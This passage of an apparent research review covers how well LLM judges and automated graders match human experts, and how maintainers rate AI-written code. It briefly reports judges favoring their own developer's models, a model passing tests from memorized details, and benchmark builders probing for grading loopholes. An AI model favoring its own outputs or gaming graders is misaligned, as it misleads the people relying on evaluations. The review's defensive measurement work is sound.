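- a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements that the task's author had written, each marked as a hit, a partial hit or a miss
- a ranking of all the answers from best to worst

The two experts who graded one memo for the grocery chain gave it average rubric scores of 4.2 and 1.8, but they nearly agreed on the checklist, with 2 and 1.5 points out of 8. Experts also agreed more on the checklist across the benchmark. Kendall's τ between two experts was 0.34 for the rankings, 0.35 for orders derived from the rubric and 0.43 for orders derived from the checklist. Six answers form 15 pairs, so a τ of 0.34 means that two experts ordered about ten pairs the same way and five the opposite way.

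The ranking of the models was still stable, because differences between individual experts average out over hundreds of tasks. Every gap between neighboring models on the rubric was statistically significant, and a typical random sample of 100 tasks would have been enough to establish the order. The ten strictest and the ten most lenient experts also produced nearly the same order.

The people who wrote the tasks also answered 33 of them. Other experts ranked these answers first 74% of the time without knowing who had written them. The human answers also met 95% of the checklist requirements, but this is weaker evidence because the same people had written the checklists.

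Arnal and colleagues then had a judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, apply the three instruments to the models' answers. The judge agreed with individual experts more closely than the experts agreed with one another.

| Kendall's τ | Two experts | Judge and one expert | Judge and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Checklist | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

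The judge also ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts, but its rubric scores were more spread out. The experts gave the best model, Fable 5, an average of 4.14 and the worst, Mistral Large, 3.04, a gap of 1.10 points. The judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72, a gap of 1.82. On the checklist, the judge scored all six models lower than the experts did, by 1 to 11 percentage points. *EuroExec* counts a task as solved if an answer averages at least 3 on the rubric and meets at least 60% of the checklist. A team that applied these cut-offs to the judge's scores could therefore get the ranking right but the share of solved tasks wrong.

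Word-overlap metrics did much worse. On 32 tasks with an expert's answer to compare against, five of the six models had ROUGE scores between 0.41 and 0.43, although the experts' rubric scores for those models ranged from 3.30 to 4.15. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 had identical ROUGE and BLEU scores but ranked second and fifth by the experts' scores.

### Is the judge's higher agreement an artifact?

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the judge's higher correlation is an artifact of its more widely spread scores. This can't be right as stated, because τ depends only on the order of the answers, and stretching the scores doesn't change that order. Ties in the experts' scores could lower their agreement, but the judge's lead is just as large in the rankings, which apparently contain no ties (the models' average ranks add up to exactly 21, and their shares of first places to 100%).

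Noise is a better explanation. Suppose each expert's score combines a view that all the experts share with an independent personal error. If each expert's scores correlate at 0.6 with the shared view, two experts' scores correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A judge whose scores correlate at 0.8 with the shared view would correlate with each expert at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A judge will therefore agree with experts more than they agree with one another whenever it tracks their shared view better than a single expert does. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a study of how users rate language models, calls human agreement the practical ceiling for a judge, but that is true only if the judge is as noisy as a person.

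However, a judge can track the experts' shared view without reading individual answers well, because the same six models answered every task and some were usually better than others. A scorer that read nothing and always ranked the models in their overall order would have a τ of about 0.4 with individual experts, higher than the experts' 0.34 with one another and not far below the judge's 0.47. We estimate this from the average ranks that *EuroExec* reports, assuming a standard model of paired comparisons.

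As far as the study reports, the judge did not see the models' names, but it might still respond to features that distinguish strong models from weak ones, such as thoroughness. A stricter test would subtract each model's average score and check whether the judge and the experts still agree about which answers were unusually good or bad for that model. Without that test, the result supports using this judge to rank models, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge can tell whether a particular memo is sound. The result also comes from a single judge.

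### Choosing a fair human baseline

The last column of the table above isn't comparable with the first, because averaging two experts removes some of their personal error and makes the average easier to match than either expert. Many studies still measure the judge's agreement with a pooled label but people's agreement with one another.

Suppose people give the correct pass-or-fail verdict 80% of the time, a judge does so 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority verdict of three people would then be correct about 90% of the time.

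| Share of matching verdicts | With one other person | With the majority of three other people |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 68% | 74% |
| The judge | 65% | 70% |

A study that reports 70% for the judge and 68% for people makes the judge look better than a person, although the judge is worse. Comparing the two within either column gives the correct ranking.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* measures this effect on three existing datasets in which people had rated summaries of code, the messages that programmers write to describe a change, and the readability of code. It calculates three gaps between people and a judge, using Krippendorff's α:

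- The raw gap is agreement among people minus the judge's agreement with the pooled label. In the example, it is 68 − 70 = −2 points.
- The matched gap replaces the first number with a held-out human's agreement. Each rater in turn takes the judge's place, and the study compares that person's scores with the median of the others. In the example, it is 74 − 70 = 4 points.
- The pairwise gap is the average agreement between two people minus the average agreement between the judge and one person. In the example, it is 68 − 65 = 3 points.

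A positive gap means that experts track one another better than the judge tracks them. The matched comparison still slightly favors the judge, because the judge is compared with the median of the whole panel, while the held-out human is compared with a median taken from one fewer person.

The study compared the best judge from each original dataset with people on nine combinations of dataset and quality. The judge had a lower α than the held-out human on all nine. The next table shows some of these results.

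| Quality rated | Two people | Held-out human and the rest | Judge and pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of Java summaries | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| How well messages say what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| How well messages say why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge falls behind the held-out human in the second column, although it appears to beat people when compared with the first. The shortfall is not statistically significant on readability and is only 0.03 on reasons for changes.

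The mismatch grows with the size of the panel. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) compared a judge with the average of 16 experts, but compared the experts with one another in pairs. The judge easily exceeded the experts' average pairwise correlation, which was only 0.158. But if the experts are all about equally noisy, the judge has to beat about 0.34, the expected correlation between one expert and the average of the other 15.

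### Contested items flatter judges even more

Comparing a judge with people on the items that people find hardest can mislead, because evaluators usually identify those items from the same ratings that they use to measure human agreement. For example, if evaluators select the items on which two people gave opposite pass-or-fail verdicts, the two people agree on none of them. Any third scorer, even a coin toss, matches one of the two people on every item, so its average agreement with them is 50% and it looks better than they do.

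*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* uses two controls for this problem. The first uses three of a panel's six raters to identify the contested items and compares the judge with the other three. The second puts a held-out human in the judge's place and uses the remaining raters to identify the contested items. If that human also appears to beat the panel, the advantage comes from how the items were selected.

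GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead over people on contested code summaries was smaller than the lead a human had in the same role. GPT-4-turbo's α with the pooled label for adequacy was 0.45 on Java and 0.41 on Python, while the held-out human's was close to zero, a matched gap of −0.43 in both languages. When a human took the judge's place, that person had a similar lead over the remaining two raters (−0.48 on Java and −0.39 on Python). On the same items and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo's lead was only −0.26 and −0.30.

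For contested messages about the reasons for a change, the choice of baseline explained most of the apparent advantage. GPT-4's raw gap was −0.24, but its matched gap was only −0.06, which is not significant, and the split-panel control reduced that to −0.03. A small but significant pairwise lead of 0.07 remained, so the study does not show that GPT-4 was worse than people on these messages.

Selecting items by agreement causes the opposite error. If all the raters gave the same score, human agreement is perfect by definition, and a judge can only match it or fall short. The study checked this by using only the other raters' scores, not the held-out human's, to decide which items were uncontested. The held-out human's α on uncontested messages then fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what had changed and to 0.76 for why, and GPT-4 was still significantly behind. On uncontested code, however, the readability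 judge's shortfall halved and was no longer significant.

### Newer judges and a single score

Stronger models did not reliably close the gap. The study ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same items. Their α values for what had changed were 0.45 to 0.54, above GPT-4's 0.41 but below the held-out human's 0.65. They scored 0.60 to 0.64 on the reasons for a change, below GPT-4's 0.75. None of the three beat the original judges on more than four of the nine comparisons.

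Two multi-agent methods, both running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, also did at least as well as the held-out human on readability, where the human's α was 0.40. CodeVisionary, in which several agents score an item and then negotiate, reached 0.52. SE-Jury, which combines verdicts from several judging strategies, reached 0.46. On the conciseness of code summaries, CodeVisionary roughly matched people, but SE-Jury had a negative α.

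To compare many judges, the study also proposes a single score called Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It measures how far a judge's scores are from each person's scores, on a scale where 0 is a scorer that draws scores at random from the human distribution and 1 is the typical distance between people. Items count for more when people are much closer to one another than the random scorer is to them. The study gives an example with three items rated from 1 to 5:

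| People's scores | Distance between people | Random scorer's distance | Weight | Judge's score | Judge's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | not counted |

The weight is the random scorer's distance minus the distance between people, or zero if that is negative. HCA divides the judge's weighted improvement over the random scorer by the people's:

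HCA = (2.00 × 1.00 + 0.67 × 1.00) / (2.00 × 2.00 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest HCA for what had changed (0.79), and QwQ-32B, an older open model, had the highest for why (0.91). The three frontier models scored between −0.32 and −0.42 on the conciseness of Java summaries, which was worse than the random scorer.

HCA can exceed 1, despite its name. In the second row of the example, the judge is closer to the people than they are to one another because it chose the middle score. CodeVisionary reached 1.13 on readability, which the study rightly does not present as evidence of superior judgment. HCA is probably also somewhat biased in people's favor, since it gives the most weight to items on which they happened to agree. It is useful for comparing judges on one dataset, but provides little evidence of whether a judge is better than a person.

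### Why the two studies can both be right

The judge in *EuroExec* outperformed individual experts, while the judges of software text mostly fell short. Arnal and colleagues compared the judge with one expert at a time, which is a fair pairwise comparison, so a mismatched baseline can't explain the difference.

Experts agreed much less in *EuroExec*, where two experts' rubric scores for the same answer correlated at only 0.29. If we model each score as a shared view plus personal error, one expert's scores correlate with the shared view at √0.29 = 0.54. For the adequacy of Java summaries, human raters' agreement of 0.81 implies that one rater correlates with the shared view at 0.90, if we treat α as a correlation. GPT-4-turbo's pairwise α of 0.56 with those raters implies that it correlates with their shared view at about 0.62. A judge with that correlation would do better than a typical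 *EuroExec* expert (0.54) but much worse than a typical rater of code summaries (0.90).

Other studies fit this pattern. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers and a judge marked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against clear yes-or-no criteria. Agreement (κ) was 0.82 between the two reviewers but only 0.64 and 0.69 between the judge and each reviewer, mostly because the judge credited answers that the reviewers failed. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared reports from automated research systems. Two experts agreed only 58% of the time, while the judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time. The study had only ten pairs of reports, so the judge's true figure could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

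Low agreement among experts leaves room for a judge to do better than a person, but doesn't guarantee that it will do even as well. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), trained raters and a judge graded documents from a field experiment. The raters agreed weakly with one another (a weighted κ of 0.21), but the judge agreed with them even less (κ of −0.21 and −0.40), partly because it was systematically more generous.

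### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

None of these figures says whether a judge is good enough to use in place of a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this decision. It needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Hold out one person.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or the held-out person is closer to the remaining people. A tie counts in favor of both.
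3. Test whether the judge's share of favorable items is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance reflects the lower cost of a judge. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose a judge is at least as close as the expert on 70% of items, and the expert is at least as close as the judge on 85%. The judge can still win with enough data, because 0.70 is greater than 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. A judge that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, but not necessarily as good as an expert.

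With their best prompts, some judges passed on nine of ten datasets. None of the six models passed on MT-Bench, which was part of the original evidence that judges match people. This is not strong evidence against judges, because the dataset contained only 120 comparisons with about two expert labels each. No model passed on ratings of news summaries with instructions alone, but two passed after the researchers added four scored examples to the prompt, probably because the examples led the judges to use the scale more as people do. Adding scored examples might also reduce the stretching in *EuroExec*, but nobody has tested this.

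The test also has the same limits as pooled labels. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label, or the average for numerical scores, so a judge that ignores every minority view would get a perfect score.

The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how α changes. The judge passes if we can be statistically confident that disagreement (1 − α) rises by less than 10%. For example, if the human ratings have an α of 0.60, α for the mixed ratings has to stay above 0.56.

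Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs (35%) passed. Using each judge's best prompt raised this to 47%. The task mattered more than the prompt. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness. On the loneliness dataset, the human raters had an α of 0.90, and replacing one of them with a judge lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.61. In 49 of the 71 passes, the judge raised the panel's agreement, as we would expect if it was less noisy than the people it replaced.

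Omar and colleagues checked the test on one dataset that had known correct answers. The test passed eight of the nine judge-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But in simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement among people (α) fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when α is at least 0.2. The test also cannot detect an error that the judge and the people share.

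### Automated graders for medical advice and professional work

OpenAI's HealthBench scores chatbot answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer advises emergency care. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion. To validate the judge, physicians graded 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. The usual measure is macro-F1, the average of a grader's F1 scores for identifying met and unmet criteria. F1 is 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives), so a perfect grader scores 1.

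GPT-4.1, the original judge, had a macro-F1 of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's medical search summaries, repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026), which trains open medical models, found that the open model Gemma 4 31B reached 0.698, compared with 0.672 when it scored physicians against one another. The physicians' score is a fair baseline because the judge and the physicians were both scored against individual physicians' labels.

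*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports the opposite result. On 52 overlapping English cases, its graders reached 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians reached 0.728 with one another. The sample is small, but the result shows that a judge's lead of two or three points over physicians does not hold on every set of cases.

Judges that agree with physicians to a similar degree may still give different scores. *MeditronFO* graded gpt-oss-120b with two judges and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores for the model at the same reasoning effort.

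| Judge | All of HealthBench | Hard subset | General criteria only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Gemma was stricter than GPT-4.1 on general criteria and more lenient on criteria written for one conversation, so scores from different judges aren't comparable. The physicians' validation labels cover only the 34 general criteria, but 85% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to a single conversation. The published macro-F1 is therefore weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on most of what it grades.

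Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench validation cases. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that differences in how strict physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in their grades, and differences between criteria another 15.8%. The rest was specific to the case. It includes both reasonable differences of opinion and slips, which can't be separated because each physician graded a case only once. Missing context or ambiguous wording made the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving raters more context might therefore reduce disagreement, although these problems explained only about 3% of the variation.

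*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three senior physicians grade 159 answers. It held out each physician in turn and compared their grades with those of the other two, asking a fourth physician to settle disagreements. Its rule for accepting the judge is less careful, because the judge passes if its confidence interval includes the physicians' average, and a smaller sample makes passing easier by widening that interval.

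*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks in 44 occupations, provides the evidence closest to agent work. Models produced documents, spreadsheets and other files, sometimes using web search and code, and experts compared these with a professional's work. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

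The five-point difference is larger than it looks, because a grader could score at least 50% by calling every comparison a tie. The agreement formula is 1 − |H − A|, where the expert's verdict H and the grader's verdict A are 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Counting only agreement above 50%, the grader achieved about three quarters of what the experts did (15.7 points out of 20.8). Both agreement rates were highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, so validation probably becomes harder as agents improve. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison and don't treat the grader as a full substitute.

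### Length, answer order and a model's own outputs

Average agreement can hide biases that matter for a particular comparison. *MeditronFO*'s trained models wrote much longer HealthBench answers than the models they started from, and its judge gave them higher scores. Adjusting for length cut one model's gain from 10.0 points to 4.6 and turned another's 3.5-point gain into a 3.3-point loss. The judge may still have been right to score the longer answers higher, since a longer answer can meet more criteria and a physician using the same rubric might also reward it. The experts in *EuroExec* showed almost no preference for length, which correlated at only 0.09 with their rubric scores and 0.11 with their checklist scores.

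The position bias that Norman and colleagues found in judges also affects medical comparisons. *MeditronFO* showed judges 576 pairs of medical answers in both orders, using only pairs on which all the clinicians had agreed. The published counts imply that the order changed at least 9% of Gemma 4 31B's verdicts and at least 21% of the verdicts of Nemotron 3.5, a weaker judge. The share may well be higher on pairs that divide clinicians. Running both orders and treating a changed verdict as a tie removes the preference for one position, but it doesn't recover the right verdict. This method lowered Gemma's agreement with the clinicians from about 79% to 76%, because the clinicians had usually picked a winner.

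On the same pairs, agreement depended on which quality was being judged. Gemma agreed with individual clinicians almost as well as they agreed with one another on clinical soundness (a κ of 0.48 compared with 0.51), but the gap was larger on safety (0.20 compared with 0.31). A team that validated only the overall verdict would miss this difference.

There is some evidence that judges favor their own developer's models. The *GDPval* grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, and its agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another on work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier findings that models prefer their own outputs. Lower agreement alone doesn't show which side the grader favored. To find out, a team would have to compare the average difference between the judge's and the experts'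 scores for each developer's models. As a simpler precaution, *JHealthBench-L* also reports a model's rank under a second judge when the first judge comes from the same developer as the model.

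## Field checks: would the people who need the work accept it?

Raters in the studies above scored outputs against written criteria or ranked them. In a field check, someone who would have to use the work says whether they would accept it. In software, this person is usually a maintainer, a developer who decides which changes enter a project. When someone proposes a change (a pull request, or patch), the maintainer can merge it, ask for revisions or turn it down. The maintainer needs no answer key and can consider things that written criteria often leave out, such as whether the next person to edit the code will understand it.

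### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An automated check runs tests taken from the original human fix, and an agent's patch has to pass all of them. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR reported a study in which maintainers judged patches instead. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 of the problems and came from five models, ranging from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

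The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally do, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had come toward being mergeable. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check this shortcut, it showed the maintainers 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, and they found valid work on only one problem.

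Maintainers can also be strict or inconsistent, so METR included 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of this baseline. If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

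The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24.2 points lower than the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Across the three projects, the adjusted gap ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

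Dividing by 68% is the same as a Rogan–Gladen correction in which the maintainers take the judge's place, with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%. It assumes that they never accept a patch that falls short. If they accepted 10% of such patches, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to

(0.34 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.68 + 0.90 − 1) = 41%

instead of 50%, so the adjustment may flatter the agents. The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 patches, its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. Across that range the average gap would be between 16 and 30 points, so the main finding survives.

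Many of the maintainers' objections to human patches seem to have been about final details, since they rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore tried a looser standard that accepted any patch rated at least 80% of the way there, and about 85% of the human patches met it. The models still scored only about half as well under this standard as they did on the tests, so objections about final details do not explain the gap.

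Some patches passed the tests but failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which makes them ordinary false passes. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Test scores alone would therefore have shown a large improvement.

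METR has weaker evidence about whether the gap is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counts only models that led the field at release. In scikit-learn, the trend is reversed.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after review, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. It thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model tested dates from late 2025, and all the patches came from one benchmark and one agent setup. The maintainers lacked the automated build and style checks they normally see. METR ran a smaller comparison earlier, in 2025, with one model, 18 tasks and its own reviewers instead of maintainers. The human fixes in that study averaged more than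 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the newer one, so the results aren't directly comparable.

### Tests that reject valid fixes

Tests can also be too strict. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of them had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation that the problem did not specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

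One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appears in the original fix but not in the problem. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore fails before the tests run. The web benchmark that rejected a full-sentence answer about Acadia had the same fault.

OpenAI found many false fails and METR found few, partly because OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, while METR mostly reviewed patches that had passed the tests. The faulty problems in OpenAI's audit make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. Even if agents had written valid fixes for all of these, and maintainers had accepted them as often as patches that passed the tests, METR's gap would have shrunk only from 24 points to about 15, so the false fails don't cancel out the false passes.

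Strict tests can also reward memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description does not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered when the project had introduced the parameter. A maintainer judging the fix on its merits would not have needed the agent to guess the name.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted this advice after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents then inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this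 as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The true share could be higher, because people reviewed only the tasks the filter flagged. Leading models had already passed 80.3% of the tasks. Since only about 70% are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks, where a pass may reflect weak tests, lucky guesses or memorized answers.

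### Research with no test suite

Much open-ended work has no tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas of language models and whether people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble what it has seen before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

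The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software but did none of the research engineering. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found its experiments "bizarre" and thought its results seemed to come from choices made after the fact. The personality traits looked hand-picked, and the training dataset was small, with little justification. Viet Nguyen's main objection to the other paper was that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and jumped to the conclusion that no such signal could. Both reviewers also found the writing nearly impenetrable.

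A rule check that ran the code would have missed these objections. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. A page-count check would have failed both papers for running onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, but it would not have assessed the research.

AI reviewers came much closer to the experts' judgment. Each agent could send its draft to a separate reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. This reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. Its final reviews raised most of the experts' main criticisms, including the hand-picked traits and the unjustified conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. An external tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts.

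The AI reviews listed the decisive faults beside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the experiments. Both agents also gave too much weight to the lenient review. An automated score might have led to the right decision on these two papers, but it did not show the agents which faults the experts thought mattered most.

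Kirgis and colleagues also point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Two bad papers provide a little evidence about specificity and none about sensitivity. Testing the same AI reviewers on the original human papers, or on others that experts had accepted, would show whether they can recognize good work.

The human verdicts have weaknesses too. Africa and Nguyen knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own approaches to the same questions, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Acceptance at NeurIPS is also an even less repeatable standard than METR's. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. However, scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are well below the borderline.

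A rejection also doesn't show which parts of the work were useful. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own. They also found a few minor results interesting. Someone who wanted help with the early stages of a project might have accepted this work, even though nobody would have published the papers.

### Turning a maintainer's standard into a repeatable grade

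Expert review on this scale is too slow to repeat for every new agent. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to write down maintainers' standards once and apply them automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026) largely keeps it. Maintainers create tasks from their own projects and write the grading criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

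| What the maintainer wants to know | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the agent's names and wording |
| Would the agent's own tests catch the fault? | Those tests must fail on the original code |
| Did the agent change only what it needed to? | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a judge |
| Does the code fit the project and read well? | A judge with a written criterion |

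Adapting the tests addresses the `get_annotation` problem, since a valid fix can use any function name. But the model may edit either the tests or the agent's code, so it could accidentally repair or hide a real fault. The check on the agent's own tests is also incomplete, because a test that always fails would satisfy it.

Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a similar part, and a thorough agent should fix both. At release, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1.

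In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Closer review often uncovered edge cases that the original developers had missed, and in one case an agent found a security flaw. This fits METR's baseline. The original changes were not necessarily good reference solutions, even though maintainers had accepted them.

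To validate the grades, the creator of each task first tries to get a bad solution accepted, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The creator then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check that the criteria accept it. Four more solutions, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, test whether the grade separates better work from worse. Devin also searches for loopholes, and an experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the task. Researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves. Cognition strengthened the audits of prompts, solutions and criteria for version 2.0.

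These steps test for both false passes and false fails, which many benchmarks don't do. The published error rate is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues say in one place that the false-pass rate is 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. They also don't say who decided which verdicts were wrong. If that person used the benchmark's own criteria, the figure measures how consistently the system applies them, not whether other maintainers would agree.

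In a more direct test, maintainers who had not written the criteria would review a random sample of agents' patches without seeing the grades. Comparing their merge decisions with the grades would give the grade's sensitivity and specificity, and having two maintainers review each patch would show how much they disagree. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison.

In one example, a task asks the agent to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, but the patch scores zero because a blocker requires the whole message to go through the function. The maintainer has a good reason to require this, because a later change to the function would otherwise affect only the first line. Another maintainer might still merge the patch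 and ask for a quick correction. Expert raters often disagree on such points, and automating one expert's rule makes the verdict repeatable but doesn't settle the disagreement.

### What happens after a merge

A maintainer can accept a bad change, so later events are useful evidence, such as a revert, which is a new change that undoes an earlier one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its changes as AI-written, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

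The share of changes that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, reverts per developer had grown 1.4-fold, while all changes had grown 1.8-fold. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

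A low revert rate is weak evidence that an agent's code changes were good. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted. The revert rate can also fall when the number of new changes rises quickly, because their faults haven't had time to appear.

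After the target was announced, AI-labeled changes were 6.7 percentage points less likely than other changes to be reverts, which undo earlier work. This does not show that colleagues undid AI-written changes less often. To measure that, a team would have to link each revert to the change it undid and follow all changes for the same length of time.

Merge rates have a different problem, which is that the review behind a merge can change. At this company, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, but the share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. A merge at the end of the study was therefore weaker evidence of a person's approval than one at the beginning, and partly reflected another AI system's review.

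Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be short of time. Across 224 organizations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Among these AI-assisted changes, those from contributors with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, while the reverse was true of changes written without AI.

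### How much an acceptance tells an evaluator

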